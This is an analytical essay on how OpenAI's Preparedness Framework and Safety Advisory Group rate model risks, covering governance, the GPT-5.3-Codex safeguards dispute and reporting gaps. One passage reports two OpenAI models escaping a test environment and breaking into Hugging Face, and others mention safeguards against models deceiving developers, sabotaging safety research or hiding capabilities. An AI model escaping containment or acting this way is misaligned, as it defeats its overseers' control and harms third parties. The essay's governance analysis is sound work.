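For GPT-5, a clear biology rating might have read: "We treat gpt-5-thinking, as released on 7 August 2025, as High at every setting and in every product. We consider gpt-5-main below High because it scored well below gpt-5-thinking on the same tests. We will repeat those tests if we retrain either model or give it new tools." The reason for gpt-5-main's rating is invented, since OpenAI published none.

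Keeping such ratings current would take some work, because OpenAI updates its models often. But the framework already calls for automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases. After a minor update, OpenAI could rerun them and publish one line saying the rating hadn't changed.

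## How does the Safety Advisory Group turn test results into a verdict?

Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides what the scores mean. It follows a written procedure that leaves the hardest decisions to the group's judgment.

### Who sits on the group, and who can overrule it

In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) called the SAG a "cross-functional body", meaning its members come from different parts of the company. The 2025 framework describes them as OpenAI leaders but doesn't give their names or number.

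The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Members serve for a year and can be reappointed. The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", so a recommendation doesn't require a vote.

Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the Safety Advisory Group in the spring of 2025. Agarwal left in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, has also left. Turnover matters more in a group that relies on judgment than in one that applies a formula, because new members can't look up how their predecessors would have decided.

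The SAG only makes recommendations. The chief executive or the designated person makes the final decision, including how much remaining risk to accept, and can decide without the group. OpenAI says the SAG can't "filibuster", or block a decision by dragging out the discussion. OpenAI's board can reverse decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand information.

This structure dates from 2023, but the 2025 version has weaker checks. In 2023, OpenAI promised to consult the board about SAG appointments and to send the board a monthly report on risks, but the 2025 text includes neither promise. OpenAI had also promised that independent auditors would check its evaluations, but it now offers outside testing only "if we deem that a deployment warrants" it. Stein-Perlman, who thinks OpenAI ignored the earlier promise, calls the new wording weaker but more honest.

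### From scores to a release decision

The 2025 procedure has six steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has an indicative threshold, fixed in advance.
2. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report, with any observations that affect how to interpret them.
3. The SAG reads the report and has three options. It can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive" to get more evidence.
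4. For a model that has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains.
5. The SAG decides whether the protections reduce the risk enough. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the protections, or recommend stronger protections or a more limited release.
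6. Leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.

The third step leaves unclear whether the SAG can choose "not crossed" for a model that passed an indicative threshold. OpenAI describes that option only for a model that stayed below the thresholds. Read strictly, this means the SAG must either find the model High or order more study. But OpenAI also writes that the finding reflects "holistic judgment", including about how sound the tests are, which seems to let the SAG discount a high score.

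OpenAI's practice in cybersecurity was looser than the strict reading. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI explains that the SAG and leadership had kept earlier models below High because they missed the threshold on "one or more" of its three tests. So a model could pass two tests and still be below High. This follows from OpenAI's view that severe attacks require all three of the skills tested, but the rule isn't in the framework.

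At the fifth step, the SAG also considers how dangerous other companies' models are. If a competitor releases a High model without comparable protections, OpenAI may weaken its own protections. It must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. The SAG must also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. This is sensible for a safety team that wants colleagues to listen, but the Preparedness Framework has no matching instruction to err towards caution when the evidence is unclear.

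### What OpenAI publishes

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each category, and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is rated High, it will also describe the safeguards. It may summarise or remove details to protect safety or intellectual property. In practice, most of this appears in the system cards.

OpenAI keeps the Capabilities Report, the Safeguards Report, and the record of the SAG's decision and reasoning inside the company. Employees can request a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on very sensitive information. An OpenAI engineer in an unrelated area may therefore be able to learn more about a verdict than an outside biosecurity expert.

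The promise to publish doesn't cover disagreements. If half the SAG thought o3 was High in biology, or if leadership overruled the group, OpenAI could leave that out of the system card without breaking the promise. Readers therefore can't tell from the card whether a verdict was unanimous or close.

### Judgment in the six cases

To reproduce a rating, an outsider would need the test results and the rule OpenAI used to interpret them. OpenAI published many of the results for the six systems but did not publish the full rule for any of them.

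| System | Judgment | What an outsider would need to reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | "Borderline medium" in persuasion | The thresholds OpenAI set before its studies |
| o1 | The same ratings before and after safety training | A rule for how much refusals can lower a rating |
| Deep research | "On the cusp" of High in biology, but still Medium | A result that would have made it High |
| o3 | Below High in all three categories | The indicative thresholds and the weight of each test |
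| ChatGPT agent | High in biology as a precaution | How likely High has to be before OpenAI takes the precaution |
| GPT-5 | High only in biology | The standard of proof for each category |

GPT-4o's persuasion rating is the closest to being reproducible, because anyone could have checked it if OpenAI had published its thresholds. Choosing those thresholds was the part that required judgment. The label "borderline" is not a level in the framework and did not change what OpenAI had to do.

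For o1, the SAG set the post-mitigation ratings equal to the pre-mitigation ones, which OpenAI says was "to err on the side of caution". The SAG could have lowered the persuasion rating, since OpenAI had trained o1 to refuse some political persuasion tasks, and safety measures lower the imaginary model's persuasion rating from Medium to Low in OpenAI's 2023 template. Ignoring those refusals was wise, because users often find ways around them. But in the same system card, OpenAI rated the released o1 Low for nuclear and radiological weapons after it refused the dangerous prompts, so an outsider who inferred a rule from either decision would have wrongly predicted the other.

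The o1 card also says that the SAG looks more closely at a result when a model meets an indicator threshold or "looks like it is approaching" one. OpenAI doesn't define "approaching", so people would disagree about which results count. On the persuasion test, for example, o1 fell between five and 15 percentile points short of OpenAI's line for superhuman performance.

Some evidence suggests that experts disagree even when they use the same definitions. In the nuclear and radiological tests of o1 and o3-mini, reviewers lowered every one of the specialists' initial High ratings. The reviewers may have been right every time, but they and the specialists had read the same conversations and come to different conclusions. The SAG's task is harder because it has to combine many kinds of evidence into one rating.

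OpenAI could measure how consistent the SAG's judgments are by giving each Capabilities Report, with the model's name removed, to a second group of experts and publishing how often the two groups agreed. If they nearly always did, "holistic judgment" would be much easier to trust, but frequent disagreement would mean that a rating depends heavily on who is on the SAG that year.

### How much time the group has

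OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card almost three months later. Pro subscribers could use deep research for about three weeks before its system card came out. OpenAI may have rated each model before release and written the card afterwards, but outsiders couldn't check the reasoning for mistakes until people were already using the product.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that its practices were still "really rigorous" and suggested this description was unfair. Both could be partly right, since automated tests can run in days and OpenAI redesigned its framework around them because it was releasing models more often.

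Deep dives are harder to speed up. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, beginners had eight weeks to complete their tasks, and the researchers also needed time to recruit them and analyse the results. If a planned launch is a week away, the SAG can ask for more study, but it can't get that kind of evidence unless leadership is willing to delay the release.

Leadership did wait in the case of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI tested for several more weeks before concluding that it was Critical in cybersecurity. A deep dive is supposed to work this way, although the first results were so alarming that a quick release would have been hard to justify.

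OpenAI has sometimes rushed its tests to finish them before a launch. Stein-Perlman suggests easing this time pressure another way, by leaving a safety margin instead of trying to do every test in the last few days. Thorough tests of one model could then cover slightly better models released soon afterwards. This would work well when progress is steady, but the jump in hacking scores between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have quickly used up a small margin.

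David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has also complained about haste. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

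Robinson objected mainly to the culture, which he told NPR was "broken", rather than to any missing rule (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). This is one former employee's view, and it doesn't show that any particular rating was wrong. But Robinson knew how the reports came together, and when a procedure relies on judgment, the people using it need time to be careful.

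### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the AI watchdog group the Midas Project accused the company of leaving out safeguards that its own framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. These safeguards were meant to protect against misalignment, which here means a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

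The accusation mattered legally because SB 53, a California law that took effect that January, requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Violations can cost millions of dollars. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

The two sides disagreed about a few words in the framework's table of thresholds. One column lists the safeguards for each level. For High cybersecurity, it includes protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The column beside it describes the risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range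 autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that it didn't look ambiguous to him. But Stein-Perlman had found the same passages confusing when the framework came out. He thought a High cybersecurity rating probably triggered the misalignment safeguards, but wasn't sure. The wording was ambiguous, then, but OpenAI had ten months to fix it before it mattered.

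The watchdog's reading fits the text better, because the condition about autonomy is not in the column that lists the requirements. Even on that reading, OpenAI might not have needed new protections, because the framework allows an inability argument here. That argument would have required good evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

A spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed the finding. But Nolan reports that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

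OpenAI applied different standards of proof to GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but as lacking autonomy because the model hadn't shown it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards. Outsiders couldn't see the SAG's reasoning, so the group's agreement did little to help them judge whether the finding was right.

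The question came up again in July, after two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). The incident meant that OpenAI could no longer use the February argument for its latest models. It doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, because it involved newer models.

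Several experts also thought the unreleased model met the definition of Critical. Johnston believed a plain reading supported this, but noted that the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", which might require a more serious kind of flaw than those the models had used. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating, and said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and oversight from the board's safety committee. When it rated Astra Critical in September, it called Astra the first model to get that rating, so the model that broke into Hugging Face evidently hadn't received it.

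### Does the framework bind anyone?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined how little OpenAI could do while still following the framework. They used affordance theory, which studies the actions an object makes possible or difficult. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry. They applied the theory to the framework's text to identify which actions it demands, requests, encourages, allows or refuses for leadership, the SAG and the board's committee.

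One analysis of the framework found many provisions that request an action and none that demand one. The framework requests that the SAG recommend safeguards for dangerous models, but allows the chief executive to reject the recommendation or skip the group entirely. The only refusal the analysis identified is that the SAG can't block leadership's decisions. It concluded that the framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices".

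That conclusion follows partly from the method. Coggins and colleagues count something as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and they note that the framework is physically just a PDF. No company policy could pass that test. They also say that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to release Medium models, because it dropped the Medium level. "Allows" would be more accurate, and the 2023 version already allowed it.

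They also say that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the board's Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI had announced a year earlier that he was no longer on it and that the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter would chair it. This makes the committee more independent than they suggest.

Their central point still holds, because the same person can choose the SAG's members, set the safety work's budget and staffing, and overrule the result. The board is the only check above that person, and Coggins and colleagues point out that its attempt to hold Altman to account in 2023 failed. It dismissed him that November, and he was back within days. Stein-Perlman expects OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wants, and doubts that the SAG, the committee or the board would object successfully.

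SB 53 changes this somewhat, since OpenAI can now be fined for breaking its own framework. But the law holds the company only to what it has written, and the framework gives the chief executive the final decision. If the chief executive released a model against the SAG's advice, that decision by itself would still follow the framework's procedure.

### The case for expert discretion

OpenAI could instead use a formula, publishing a pass mark for every test and rating a model High if it passed enough of them. Anyone could then check the verdict, and leadership would find it harder to pressure the people giving it.

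But the tests aren't good enough to decide the verdict by formula. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI lists important limitations of all three of its hacking tests. CVE-Bench, for example, covers only web applications. Under a formula, high scores would count as proof of a danger that the tests don't fully measure.

Formulas can also miss dangers. Someone reading a model's attempts can notice spurious failures, as METR did with o1, but a formula would count them as real ones. ChatGPT agent is a better example, because a formula based on automated scores would probably have given it the same biology rating as o3. OpenAI could treat the agent as High only because it didn't have to follow the scores.

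A published cutoff might also tempt a company to keep models just below it, or to train them in ways that lower the score without making them safer. A group that can look at other evidence is more likely to notice this.

These are good reasons to let experts rate a model as more dangerous than its scores suggest, but weaker reasons to let them rate it as less dangerous, because commercial pressure would push them in that direction. OpenAI could let the SAG raise a rating on judgment alone, but require a deep dive and published reasons to keep a model below High once it has passed an indicative threshold. The strict reading of the third step already comes close to this, but doesn't require published reasons.

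### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy to show how it complies with California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new policy refers to the framework for how the company makes release decisions, so the SAG keeps the same powers and leadership still makes the final decision.

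The most useful addition in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a written justification for accepting a model's risks, informed by the SAG's recommendations. It must include "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For GPT-5, one such condition might have been that new supporting software made the model much better at hacking. XBOW's report of such an improvement would then have given OpenAI a clear reason to reopen its verdict.

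There are also new rules for keeping reports current. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its report if it has good reason to think something, such as further training or a serious incident, has seriously weakened the case for accepting the risks. It will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, even though people may keep using the old one.

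The new policy says less about how the SAG should reach a verdict. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk, but gives no numbers. Its only example of a margin is treating a model as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI can't rule that out. The Preparedness Framework uses the phrase "holistic judgment" for how OpenAI finds that a model has reached a threshold, and the new policy explicitly extends it to finding that a model has not.

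The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for European purposes, but the policy doesn't specify whether they could stop a release. OpenAI will review the policy at least once a year and publish any major changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

OpenAI commits to publishing details of its risk assessments, but not the written justification. Publishing the conditions would reveal little that could help an attacker and would let outsiders tell OpenAI when one had been met.

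## What does the scorecard leave out?

On its web page about deep research, OpenAI lists four risk categories with the word "Medium" under each. The release depended on whether any rating was High, and the scorecard shows that none was. It doesn't show how close the model came to High or how sure OpenAI was. OpenAI gave some, but not all, of this information in the text of its system cards.

| Missing from the scorecard | Example | What OpenAI gave in the text |
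|---|---|---|
| Distance to the next level | Deep research was close to High in biology | The phrase "on the cusp" |
| Scores that would have changed the rating | The persuasion thresholds OpenAI set before testing GPT-4o | Nothing |
| Confidence | OpenAI tested o1 on nuclear weapons without classified information | A warning about this limit, but no probability |
| Conflicting results | GPT-4o's persuasion rating was Medium for text and Low for voice | Both ratings |
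| Disagreement among reviewers | Specialists first rated four of o1's nuclear and radiological conversations High, and other experts then lowered the ratings | The number of conversations, but not the experts' reasons |
| How long the rating may last | OpenAI expected its models to reach High in biology soon after deep research | "In the near future", but no date |

OpenAI calculated confidence intervals for deep research's scores by resampling the model's attempts at each question while keeping the questions fixed, and it warned that this can make the intervals too narrow. If a model answered the same 30 of 108 questions correctly every time, this method would give an interval of zero width, although the model's success rate on questions of that kind could be anywhere from about 20% to 37%, at 95% confidence. Even an accurate interval would not show whether a model with High capability would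 have scored higher.

### The width of "Medium"

OpenAI rated both GPT-4o in persuasion and deep research in biology Medium. GPT-4o had only just reached that level, while OpenAI thought deep research was about to reach High.

Mowshowitz used decimals to make such differences visible, giving the older model GPT-4 Turbo 2.1 for cybersecurity and 1.5 for persuasion on a scale where 1 is Low and 4 is Critical. If 2 is the bottom of Medium and 3 the bottom of High, GPT-4o's persuasion might be a 2.0 and deep research's biology a 2.9. (Those two figures are invented.)

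The difference matters because safeguards take months to build. A company with a model at 2.0 can reasonably wait to build them, but at 2.9 it needs them nearly ready. OpenAI treated a model as High in biology less than five months after publishing deep research's rating. No model reached High in persuasion before OpenAI dropped the category.

### Four kinds of weapon and a missing row

OpenAI's CBRN rating for o1 combined two findings, Medium for chemical and biological threats and Low for radiological and nuclear ones. The scorecard reported only the higher one, which is cautious, but a reader concerned about nuclear weapons would have come away with the wrong rating. That reader also wouldn't have known that the Low rating, unlike the Medium one, depended on the released model's refusals.

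For deep research, OpenAI did not rate nuclear and radiological threats separately and wrote only that the model could not meaningfully assist with them. In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI labelled the rating "Biological Threats" instead of CBRN, which was more accurate because it had reported only biological tests in that category.

The 2023 template also had a fifth row, "Unknown Unknowns", for kinds of catastrophic risk not yet identified. OpenAI promised to keep searching for such risks and to add categories when it found them. But its scorecards for GPT-4o, o1 and deep research have only the four named categories. The 2025 framework has no equivalent row. OpenAI now requires an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm before it tracks a risk, so an unknown risk could never qualify.

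A rating in the unknown unknowns row would have been hard to justify. OpenAI rated the imaginary model in its template Low there, and listed evidence for every row but that one. Still, the row was a reminder that the other four might not cover everything. Mowshowitz gave GPT-4 Turbo 2.2 for unknown unknowns, the model's highest score in any row, and objected to OpenAI's new approach of revising the framework once a risk becomes known. A sentence about where OpenAI had looked and what it had found would have been more useful than a level.

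### Did it help to drop Low and Medium?

OpenAI said it dropped the two lower levels in April 2025 because they had played no operational part in its preparedness work. That is true of its release decisions, but the Medium rating did affect other work. In the o1 card, OpenAI reports that it had enhanced monitoring for CBRN and persuasion risks "given their Medium designation". Seven weeks before the new framework, it gave deep research's Medium ratings as one reason for strengthening its safety measures. It also wrote that the model's hacking ability called for more evaluation, monitoring and mitigation. Perhaps OpenAI meant only that the framework had never required any of this.

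Mowshowitz granted that one could call the lower levels non-functional, since every decent model was by then at least Medium, but he was sorry to lose them. They had given people a clear chart and a scale for growing danger, and had let them ask how dangerous Medium was and what might change that.

He is right about the early ratings. When OpenAI raised cybersecurity from Low to Medium in February 2025, readers could see that something had changed. But deep research was already Medium in every category, so the next increase the old scale could show was to High, and OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity a year later. Under the old levels, the cybersecurity rating would probably have stayed at Medium for that whole year, even while scores on OpenAI's hacking challenges rose from 27% to 76% in fifteen weeks. "Medium" would have given readers no warning of that rise, just as "below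 High" gave them none.

Dropping the levels also spared OpenAI from defending its Low ratings, which had been some of its least convincing. The change did little harm by itself, but OpenAI made a mistake by not replacing the old levels. It could have published each model's scores beside the scores it would expect from a High model.

### What the longer explanations restore

The wording of the verdicts has become more informative. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that the Safety Advisory Group "determined" that both models were below High. Three months later, OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent* card that it had "decided to treat" the launch as High despite lacking definitive evidence. The later wording separates what OpenAI found from what it chose to do. OpenAI used the same wording for GPT-5 and called its approach precautionary, which a one-word rating could not have conveyed.

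Later cards also include more outside testing and a few thresholds. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published the threshold for its test of tacit biological knowledge, but not the one for its debugging test for self-improvement.

OpenAI also doesn't say how likely it thinks it is that a verdict is wrong, how much weight it gave each test, or whether anyone in the Safety Advisory Group objected. Forecasts sometimes appear outside the cards. For example, OpenAI gave the press its forecast about o3's successors (Fortune, 2025), but people deciding how to use o3 would have found it most useful beside o3's rating.

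### One verdict written out in full

OpenAI's published summary of o1's biology rating gives only the laboratory-skill premise as a reason the model isn't rated High. The full argument also draws on the rest of the card. "Unstated" marks the premises that OpenAI left readers to supply.

1. A model is High if it enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or if it helps people with basic training enough for them to create a threat.
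2. Creating a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skills.
3. *Unstated:* People with basic training lack these skills, and can't learn them elsewhere while o1 supplies the knowledge.
4. o1 can't replace the skills.
5. *Unstated:* o1 also can't coach a beginner well enough to make up for them. A model that could would have scored higher on the written tests.
6. *Unstated:* What is true of biological threats is also true of chemical ones.
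7. o1 doesn't enable experts to develop novel threats. Specialists tried 34 scenarios and rated none of them High.
8. *Unstated:* A determined misuser couldn't get much more out of o1 than the testers did.
9. The released o1 is no more capable than the near-final version OpenAI tested.

Writing out the premises makes it easier to see where the argument is weak. The third premise is doubtful because, in the trial by Hong and colleagues, most of the beginners who had only the internet managed to grow cells. The eighth fits badly with OpenAI's statement that its results are a lower bound.

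OpenAI did address the ninth. It said the changes after the near-final version mainly made o1 better at following instructions and formats, and judged that the earlier results still applied. But OpenAI had attributed o1's low hacking scores mainly to weaker instruction-following, so the last round of training may have made o1 better at hacking. OpenAI reported no hacking results for the released version.

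A fuller verdict would also include what the table above lists as missing. OpenAI could have added a statement like this one, which uses invented figures, without helping anyone make a weapon: "We think there is a 10% chance that o1 is High. We would have rated it High if it had clearly helped beginners in a laboratory, or if the specialists had rated two of their scenarios High. One of our reviewers thought it was High already. We expect a successor to reach High within nine months."

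### Outside proposals

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cover much of this in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They set out 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They want developers to publish which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Other criteria cover predictions about the near future, the time available to interpret results before release, and notable disagreements. The checklist includes the uncertainty in each score, but not the company's confidence in its verdict.

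In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three authors had helped to write STREAM, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. For o3, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its ProtocolQA test, and 8 of 22 for its long questions about creating a biological threat. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. No company gave an example question, a full account of its elicitation, or the conditions under which it would have reached a different conclusion.

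They also found that the choice of test format hid a model's progress. On OpenAI's version of the virology test, where each question has one correct answer to pick, o1 and o3 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed this recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 card. But readers of the card would have thought o3 was no better than o1 at virology questions.

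A company could meet every STREAM criterion and still draw the wrong conclusion, because the standard covers only the quality of the reporting. Its first version also leaves out tests with human participants and experts' attempts to get dangerous help, which were some of the best evidence about o1. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues (2025) propose reporting more about the people who do the testing, having found that most evaluation reports omit their backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. OpenAI explained that a senior member of its national security team had found the nuclear specialists who tested o1, but it didn't explain how the six biology experts were found.

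Stein-Perlman raised a more basic objection in June 2025. He argued that AI companies' evaluation reports mostly don't support their claims, because the companies usually don't explain why strong results indicate safety. A companion post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, criticizes OpenAI's biology rating for o3 because OpenAI doesn't say how it reached its conclusion or "what results would change its mind". To fix this, OpenAI would have to state premises like the third and fifth in the list above, not just give more detail about the tests.

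He is right about the biology verdicts on o1, deep research and o3, but too harsh on o3's cybersecurity verdict, because OpenAI described simulated networks that a High model should get through and o3 didn't. OpenAI's claim about o1 in biology was poorly supported but probably true.

### Reasons for saying less

Some details are dangerous to publish. A full account of how testers got the most out of a model could help someone misuse it, and a list of the questions it answered well might show which parts of a harmful plan it could help with. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies leave out such details, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. This works only if the body has the time and expertise to check the details. Companies may also want to keep elicitation methods secret because they are commercially valuable,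 and OpenAI's framework allows the company to withhold details to protect intellectual property.

Publishing test questions can also ruin a test if models are later trained on them. Reed and colleagues reply that one example question gives away little, and that a company can remove sensitive parts such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in its 2024 study of GPT-4.

Neither danger applies to most of what the scorecard leaves out. Publishing a pass mark of 36.4% or a dissenting vote would not show anyone how to make a weapon. Announcing that a model is close to High might attract people who want to misuse it, but OpenAI said this about deep research while people were already using it.

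A company that relies on holistic judgment has a harder time stating in advance what would change its verdict. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for examples of evidence that would raise concern. The company could revise these examples later.

The best defence of the scorecard is that people can read it in a few seconds. The o1 card lists ten kinds of chemical and biological test, and few journalists or customers will work through them all. But OpenAI could keep the one-word rating and add one line, such as "Biology: Medium, close to High, likely to reach High this year".
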